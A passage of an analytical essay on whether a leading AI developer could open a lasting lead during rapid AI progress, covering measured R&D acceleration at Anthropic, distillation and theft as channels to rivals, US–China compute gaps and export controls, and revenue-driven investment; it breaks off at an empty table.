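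The uncertainty in forecasts of the date is far larger than the gap between the companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The team, which includes Kokotajlo, belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Their methods gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. With that much uncertainty, a two-week lead in November 2026 is almost no guide to who will be first. A failed training run or a short pause for safety tests could easily reverse the order.

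### Whether one company is already speeding up more than the others

Outsiders know more about Anthropic than about any other AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team from METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. The team examined employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

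The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

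When the team included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations, both about measurement rather than other companies accelerating less than Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse than they are. Neither explanation gives a separate speed for OpenAI or Google.

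Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks that explanation no longer works once the unreleased internal models are included. He adds that an estimate published with another Claude model six weeks earlier had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

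Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI improves through both better software and more training compute. If compute growth hasn't changed, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

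Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter about equally, the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up in software progress, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the requirement is higher still after several months. Cotra estimates about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

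Cotra's reasoning implies that AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new, faster pace. A leader whose AI stopped becoming more useful would slow down, while a follower that had not yet used up the same easy improvements could keep going. The gap would then close, much as it does when progress hits a ceiling.

Cotra's calculation is also a reason not to compare companies by how much their employees produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as those measures. Research needs more than code, so a company can ship a lot of code without learning much.

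OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November and tracks the company's progress with an OpenAI version of the capabilities index and counts of code and experiments. But each company uses its own index, and the September report gives OpenAI's impression that AI tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" without quantifying the effect.

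In November 2026, OpenAI's best public model roughly matched Anthropic's. If Anthropic had progressed at twice its old rate for a year while OpenAI continued at Anthropic's old rate, Anthropic would have gained a year of progress on OpenAI. Anthropic had not started far behind, either. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, nearly all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that it was ahead in the areas that mattered. This evidence is indirect, and unreleased models could be hiding a gap, but the most likely explanation is that OpenAI has accelerated too.

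The acceleration so far is also too small to turn a lead of weeks into a large advantage. At twice the old speed, a two-week lead equals about a month of progress at the old rate. The acceleration matters more for companies that are further behind. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimated that Chinese developers were about eight months behind and possibly falling further back. At double speed, an eight-month gap equals 16 months of progress at the old rate, unless Chinese companies can copy the leaders sooner than that.

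The speed may not stay at double for long. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. One of their calculations assumes that the speed-up from AI was only 1.2 times in May, which makes the forecast slower because it implies that the speed-up has grown more slowly than their model would otherwise suggest.

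These forecasts rest heavily on data from one company, and much of that data is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the METR team had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. If Anthropic is right, its rivals could still use some of what it has learned, which suggests that the companies haven't all made the same discoveries.

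Governments and rivals might therefore not notice at once if one company pulled away. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

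METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. The review was published in November, almost four months later. If AI progress were ten times faster, those four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's pace.

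## How ideas and models reach rivals

A follower can do its own research, learn from the leader's papers and products, hire the leader's staff, train on the leader's models, or steal its work. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about new products and processes. Rivals generally heard of a firm's decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

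Rivals still had to build their own version, so copying took longer than finding out. AI developers have been much quicker, with open-weight models recently matching closed ones within roughly three to seven months, including training time. Mansfield's figures are therefore too long for AI today, but they suggest that it was unusual to keep an industrial secret for even two years, long before anyone could copy a product over the internet.

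### Publications and product launches

A published paper gives rivals a method they can repeat. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas took to spread through the American economy. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations appear only after the second firm has done and published its own work, which helps explain why these lags are much longer than Mansfield's.

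A company can also reveal a lot without publishing a method. Davidson's example is OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computation to answer. Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to reproduce, since rivals now knew that the approach worked and was worth paying for. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later.

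The announcement may not fully explain that. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*. DeepSeek might also have been working on reasoning models already, in which case four months understates how long copying takes.

Chinese AI companies still publish a lot, unlike the leading American ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes many Chinese companies building on each other's innovations, and thinks American companies could do little to compete if this took off. Sharing helps the followers catch up as a group, but it also helps the leader, which can read their papers without publishing its own.

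### People who talk or change jobs

Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that AI researchers discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends. A researcher who changes jobs can pass on even more, including which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. Companies seldom publish these details, and a rival would otherwise need time and chips to learn them.

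Ideas could reach rivals through gossip within days of a discovery, but Lambert gives no figures, and gossip is hard to measure. Such gossip would help explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are so close together even though they publish little, but they may also be making the same discoveries independently.

### Training on a rival's model

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, copies some of what the stronger model can do without revealing how its developer built it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example. This small language model kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% as much computing power for training.

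In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

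So a rival can start copying a released model within a day, but how much it gains is much less clear. Anthropic counted exchanges but did not measure how much they improved the three companies' models. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for limits on chip exports to China, which it supports. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

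The dispute then moved to governments. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum in April that accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Fable 5 had become public 37 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. If the accusation is right, Moonshot needed at most 37 days to get material from a public frontier model into its own product.

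But the public evidence for the accusation is thin. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no proof of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. In a reply translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American claims "lack any actual evidence" and apply a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry also complained that the United States was ignoring how soon Chinese models follow American ones. The short gap doesn't help settle the question, since either skilled research or successful copying would be expected to produce it.

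The ministry is right that American companies train on Chinese models. According to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The White House made a similar distinction, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), defending open-weight models and "legitimate" distillation while accusing Moonshot of theft.

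Lambert thinks distillation probably explains much of how open models keep up but is becoming less important. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores instead of imitating a teacher. Copiers may be adapting. Anthropic reported that some of the exchanges were meant to produce tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers. But a company can distil only models it has access to, so a leader that keeps its best model private prevents rivals from distilling it.

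### Stolen secrets

The Linwei Ding case shows how much one employee can take and how slow the legal response can be. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages of confidential information. Prosecutors said it covered the hardware and software Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and some of the files were chip designs.

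Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage counts, because the evidence didn't show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

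On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex (*Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

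Ding's clumsy theft went on for many months at one of the world's richest technology companies, so a capable intelligence service could presumably do better. But the case is weak evidence about copying delays, because the verdict established what he took, not how much time it saved anyone. Two and a half years passed between the first charges and the sentence. In a takeoff that lasts months, the threat of prosecution might still deter an employee, but a court could not undo the damage in time.

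### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model and train it further. A rival that steals the weights gets a finished product, whereas one that steals documents still has to understand them and put them to use.

The legal use of open-weight models gives some idea of how useful access to a rival's model can be. Fortune reported that the American coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. Cursor didn't have to repeat Moonshot's research or pay to train a model from scratch.

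Weights don't contain a full account of how the developer made them, so a thief would normally fall behind again when the leader built its next model. But a thief who stole a model that could do AI research would also get much of the leader's research ability, and could have the model look for the next improvements. This is why Aschenbrenner worried that a single theft could let China start its own intelligence explosion. How fast that explosion went would still depend on how many chips China had for running the stolen model and for experiments.

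### Leaks from an automated laboratory

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about what would happen to these channels if AI systems took over the research. Kokotajlo expects leaks through people to almost stop. Today thousands of employees know something a rival would want, and some of them talk, leave or spy. He argues that in a fully automated laboratory, the number of people who know the important secrets could fall to zero, and no human spy could join a workforce of AI systems. He also thinks it would be much easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. He expects hacking to become harder too, at least for a rival whose own AI is less advanced.

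Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but doubts that they account for much of the spread of technology. He thinks selling and publicising o1, for instance, probably helped rivals more than spies did, though he allows that spies may be unusually important in AI. Selling AI abroad and having new machines built there would continue as long as it was profitable, and buyers would learn something from each sale.

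Kokotajlo doubts that buyers would learn to copy the leader's products in time. He thinks a product might be obsolete before anyone has copied it, and he expects people to be unable to understand many products that a superintelligence designs, or to reproduce the delicate processes needed to make them. Davidson expects the buyers to have strong AI to help them. Kokotajlo accepts that copying might then speed up almost as much as invention, but only if the buyers' AI were about as good as the leader's. If it were six months behind, he thinks they would copy faster than unaided people but still more slowly than the leader invents.

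How far behind a follower falls also depends on which parts of copying speed up. Suppose copying an advance takes four months today: one to find out about it, two to work out how to reproduce it, and one to train a new model. Research then becomes ten times as fast. If all three steps speed up equally, copying takes 12 days, and the follower is still four months of progress behind, measured at today's pace. If only the second step speeds up, copying takes 2.2 months, and the leader makes 22 months of progress in that time.

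MiniMax switched quickly to a new version of Claude, which suggests that the first step can already be very short for a product sold to the public. For a model that its developer uses only internally, the first step could last until somebody leaks or steals the details.

Competition between leading developers would therefore do a lot to keep technology spreading. Davidson points out that if several American developers are nearly tied, each has a reason to sell access to foreign companies, even ones that will use it to copy American technology. A single dominant developer would have more to lose from copying and could refuse to help copiers. The near-tie of late 2026 fits Davidson's assumptions better than Kokotajlo's. But Kokotajlo's argument would apply to a company that got several months ahead and stopped selling its best models, and the company would have more to gain from secrecy the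 further ahead it got.

Kokotajlo probably goes too far in expecting the number of informed people to reach zero. Someone has to decide what the AI systems work on and check what they have done, and governments or outside inspectors may insist on access. Automation also moves knowledge from thousands of people's heads into files, so a secretive company would have fewer leaks but could lose far more in a single theft.

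### Ideas that need computing power

A rival that learns about an advance may still gain little from it if it lacks computing power. Epoch AI argues that some improvements in AI software help mainly in large training runs. Its main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In one set of experiments, the transformer matched the LSTM's performance with 6.3 times less computing power in a small training run, and with 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. A company that understood transformers but could afford only the smaller run would have got about a quarter of the efficiency gain.

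Both runs were tiny by modern standards. Extrapolating the trend to a run the size of a recent frontier model gives a more than 20,000-fold saving, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that scale, so Epoch AI treats the result as suggestive. If the pattern holds, a leaked idea helps rivals most when they have nearly as much computing power as the leader. The leading American companies could then gain a lot from each other's secrets, while a Chinese company with far fewer chips would gain less.

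Epoch AI also thinks that better training data may account for most of the recent progress in software. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, and a rival that hears about a new training method doesn't also get the data that made it work. Distillation can partly make up for a rival's lack of data and computing power, because the rival can train on answers from a model that the leader built with its own data and computing power.

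### Signs that copying is getting slower

The clearest warning would be leading companies using their models internally for longer before selling them. Even a distiller able to respond within a day could do nothing during the 105 days between Anthropic's employees getting Claude Mythos Preview and the public getting Fable 5. One delay of this length doesn't prove a new trend, since OpenAI held GPT-4 back for longer, but several longer delays in a row would.

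Publication is a less useful sign because the leading companies already publish little. More informative signs would be companies no longer explaining what their new models can do, offering their best models only to selected customers, or letting fewer employees see research details. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are a small example of such secrecy.

Followers' lags are the most direct evidence of how ideas reach them, but they are easy to misread. If leaders wait longer to release their models, followers' lags should grow by about as much as the added delay if they depend heavily on distillation, and hardly change if they mostly make their own discoveries. A chip shortage could also make Chinese companies fall further behind, even if they were learning the leader's secrets as quickly as before. If American companies with plenty of chips also began to fall behind the leader, secrecy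 would be a more likely explanation.

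## Computing power and export controls

Computing power spreads much more slowly than ideas. A developer can try a new training method the day after hearing about it, but to get more chips it has to buy them, smuggle them or wait for them to be made. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and the US government has restricted chip exports since October 2022 to keep that lead. But Chinese models trail American ones by only months, although such a large gap in computing power seems to imply a lag of years.

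### Why a lead in chips is hard to copy

Data centres take years to build. Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing land there in October 2023, and the first building was running AI chips by June 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, buildings at the site take about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. The machines that print the most advanced chips take longer to develop. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think China probably won't have its own machines of this kind until after 2030.

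Chips also limit how many AI researchers a country can run at once and how many experiments they can do. A country with seven times as many chips can run seven times as many copies of an equally good model, even if its research doesn't go seven times as fast.

But the leader has to keep adding chips to stay ahead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past year make up about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold. A country would therefore fall behind quickly if it lost access to new chips, and one that gained access could soon catch up.

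The American lead in computing power depends on Taiwan. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If a war stopped its factories, the United States would keep the chips it had but could add few new ones.

### Who has the computing power

Researchers usually measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing speed. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

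Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, one of its closest competitors.

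China is even further behind in chip production than in the number of chips it has. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its output would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000, less than 4% as much. Google's chips add to the American advantage, with shipments of about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

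In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power Horinger's buildings could use, and sales data to estimate which Huawei chips were inside. They estimated Horinger's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of Colossus 2's.

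That figure compares two individual sites, and the national gap is smaller. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share of computing power, China has about 14% as much as the United States. But the size of the largest sites still matters, because a very large model is easier to train in one place. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch, while Horinger will probably reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

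### Turning a compute gap into time

A developer with fewer chips can match an older model once software has become efficient enough to need fewer. If the developer's own supply of chips stays the same, the wait is

years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gap in computing power is worth 2.303/1.099, or about 2.1 years.

The actual rate is uncertain. The reference page *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, so a tenfold gap could be worth anything from 1.4 to 3.9 years. That estimate also predates reasoning models. Forethought's more recent model of an intelligence explosion assumes a doubling every three months, which is 16 times a year. The choice between the two rates matters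 more than the choice of which compute gap to use:

| Gap | Compute ratio | Worth, if efficiency doubles every 8 months | Worth, if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, chips added since 2022 | 7.2 | 1.9 years | 0.7 years |
| A tenfold gap | 10 | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 26 | 3.1 years | 1.2 years |

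### Why Chinese models are only months behind

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to seven months behind, much less than the 1.9 years in the table. At least part of the discrepancy arises because the formula holds the follower's computing power constant. If China's computing power also grows 2.5 times a year, the formula should use the efficiency gain multiplied by 2.5. The national gap then corresponds to a lag of about a year at the slower rate of software progress and about six months at the faster one. If Forethought's rate is right, this correction may explain the whole discrepancy.

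If the slower rate is right, about six more months need explaining. Chinese developers use more chips than the official trade implies. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total, so smuggling may have increased China's computing power by half. By the same formulas, that increase is worth two to five months. Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, but there is no good public estimate of how much this adds.

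The national totals also include a lot of computing power that isn't used to build the best models. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably goes to other uses. Google and Meta, for instance, need many chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. This narrows the gap between leading developers only if American companies use a larger share of their chips this way than Chinese companies do. Chinese technology companies run similar services, so such a difference probably isn't the main explanation.

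Distillation is a more plausible explanation, since it lets a follower benefit from the leader's computing power. If it plays a large part, Chinese developers could stay close behind for years without having enough chips to take the lead.

The lag may not stay short. The gap in new chips is more than three times the gap in chips already in use, and new chips soon make up most of those in use. Unless China can import, smuggle or rent many more chips, its disadvantage will grow.

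### American export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that the rules allowed. In October 2023, BIS banned the first of these, including the H800, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of some models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It had blocked sales of the H20 to China in April but reversed that decision in the summer. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was necessary to get China to resume exporting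 essential materials.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so three million would have more than three times the processing power of Huawei's output for 2026.

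The rules became stricter again in November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip might still rent one abroad. A BIS (2026) rule to close this gap took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

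The rule also tightens export controls on chips by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet certain conditions. It formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule, including the restriction on model weights.

The export controls have been difficult to enforce. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though trade records can disagree for other reasons. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he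 also said Nvidia had complied with the controls.

Huang defended Nvidia by saying that it sells chips to other companies, which build them into computers (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). This makes enforcement difficult, because the chips can change hands several times before they reach a data centre. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The new rule covers all three countries, but it's too recent for anyone to know whether it works.

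### What China can make for itself

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it busy. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found memory from South Korean companies and processors from TSMC. Huawei had stockpiled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

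Chinese companies are already doing useful work with Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek runs a substantial part of the traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. DeepSeek also published the software it uses for this, so other companies can copy it. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had earlier served most of its users with Western chips, and its attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

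Running a finished model is easier than training a new one. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and badly documented. But running models on Huawei chips can still help with training because it frees better chips for work on the next generation of models, as the researcher Zhong Xinlong points out in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's official science newspaper, 科技日报.

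Huawei is also less far behind in memory bandwidth, which matters for running AI researchers because it often determines how fast a model can write its answers. Its Ascend 950DT has about a seventh of the processing speed of Nvidia's B300 but half the memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI thinks the two chips may offer equal bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei makes too few of them. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre that would use half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would have about as much processing power as Horinger has now.

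### Whether the controls preserve the lead

The best argument for the controls is that they restrict what China finds hardest to replace. Without the most advanced printing machines, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei can compensate by making larger chips and connecting more of them, but larger chips have more defects, and connecting more chips uses more power and reduces speed. Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling AI chips abroad. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

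Critics argue that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to build substitutes for Nvidia's chips. If DeepSeek could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, it would have little reason to spend months making Huawei's work well. Each large customer that switches helps fund Huawei's next chip and fix its software. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese developers can already train large models without Nvidia.

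China's memory makers are improving quickly too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does by then, up from nearly three times. Together, these make a gap of about 100 times, so Huawei's output of computing power could stay near 1% of Nvidia's despite the new memory.

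China's government wants to be self-sufficient and would probably have tried to replace American chips anyway, so the export controls are not the only cause of the Chinese substitutes. But they may have brought the substitutes forward by some years. If so, the controls give the United States a larger lead now in exchange for a smaller one later, which on Epoch's projections means after 2030. That exchange looks good if takeoff happens before then, as Lifland and colleagues expect, but much more doubtful if it happens in the 2040s.

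### If computing power limits the takeoff

The value of a lead in chips also depends on what drives the takeoff. If the driver is better software that both sides can get, chips soon matter much less. At Forethought's median speed-up, software efficiency would double about every 11 days, so a side with a tenth of the chips would be only about five weeks behind. A follower that had to find the improvements itself would take longer, because it would have fewer chips for research.

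If progress depends mostly on large experiments and training runs, the country with more chips moves faster at every stage, even when its rivals know all its ideas. Suppose the leader is s times as fast as the follower at each stage and completes its takeoff in time T. Then

lead at the end = lead at the start + (s - 1) × T

If the United States progressed twice as fast as China and took a year to make a given advance, China would take two years, so a six-month US lead would grow to 18 months. The lead would grow in time as well as in progress.

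But a takeoff limited by chip supply would probably be slower. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of it, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production, and the industry is already spending close to $1 trillion a year. A longer takeoff would give other countries time to smuggle chips, build factories or withhold the machines and materials that the leader needs to make more chips. American export controls would therefore be most valuable in a takeoff that depends heavily on chips but ends before China can make enough of its own.

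## Whether revenue, data and talent make a lead grow

A company with the best AI models can earn more from them and spend the money on chips for the next ones. Its customers may also supply useful training data, and its success attracts staff and investors. If these feedback loops are strong enough, a lead could keep growing without an intelligence explosion. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took in enormous sums thanks to them, but neither stayed ahead of the other for long.

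### Revenue and investment

Anthropic is the best example of the revenue loop. According to the investment firm InterCapital, its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $47 billion by late May 2026. By the end of October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Annualised revenue projects about a month of sales over a full year, so a fast-growing company's revenue over the past year is much lower than its annualised figure. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about half of it from the third quarter.

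The company is spending on the same scale. It has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that cost before the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue in October. Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that the company's September prospectus listed $518 billion of computing that it largely couldn't cancel. Contracts like these let a company with high sales today secure a large supply of chips for years. But Anthropic has to pay for some of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, so the contracts would become a heavy burden if sales stopped growing.

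Anthropic has raised far more cash from investors than its business has produced. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026), while its initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026) to $1.5 trillion at the offering (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The loop therefore depends largely on investors' expectations, which can rise much faster than profits but can also fall quickly.

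OpenAI has stayed at the frontier while making much larger operating losses. Its latest audited accounts, which became public through the press, cover 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts that year's revenue at $13.07 billion and costs at $34 billion. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
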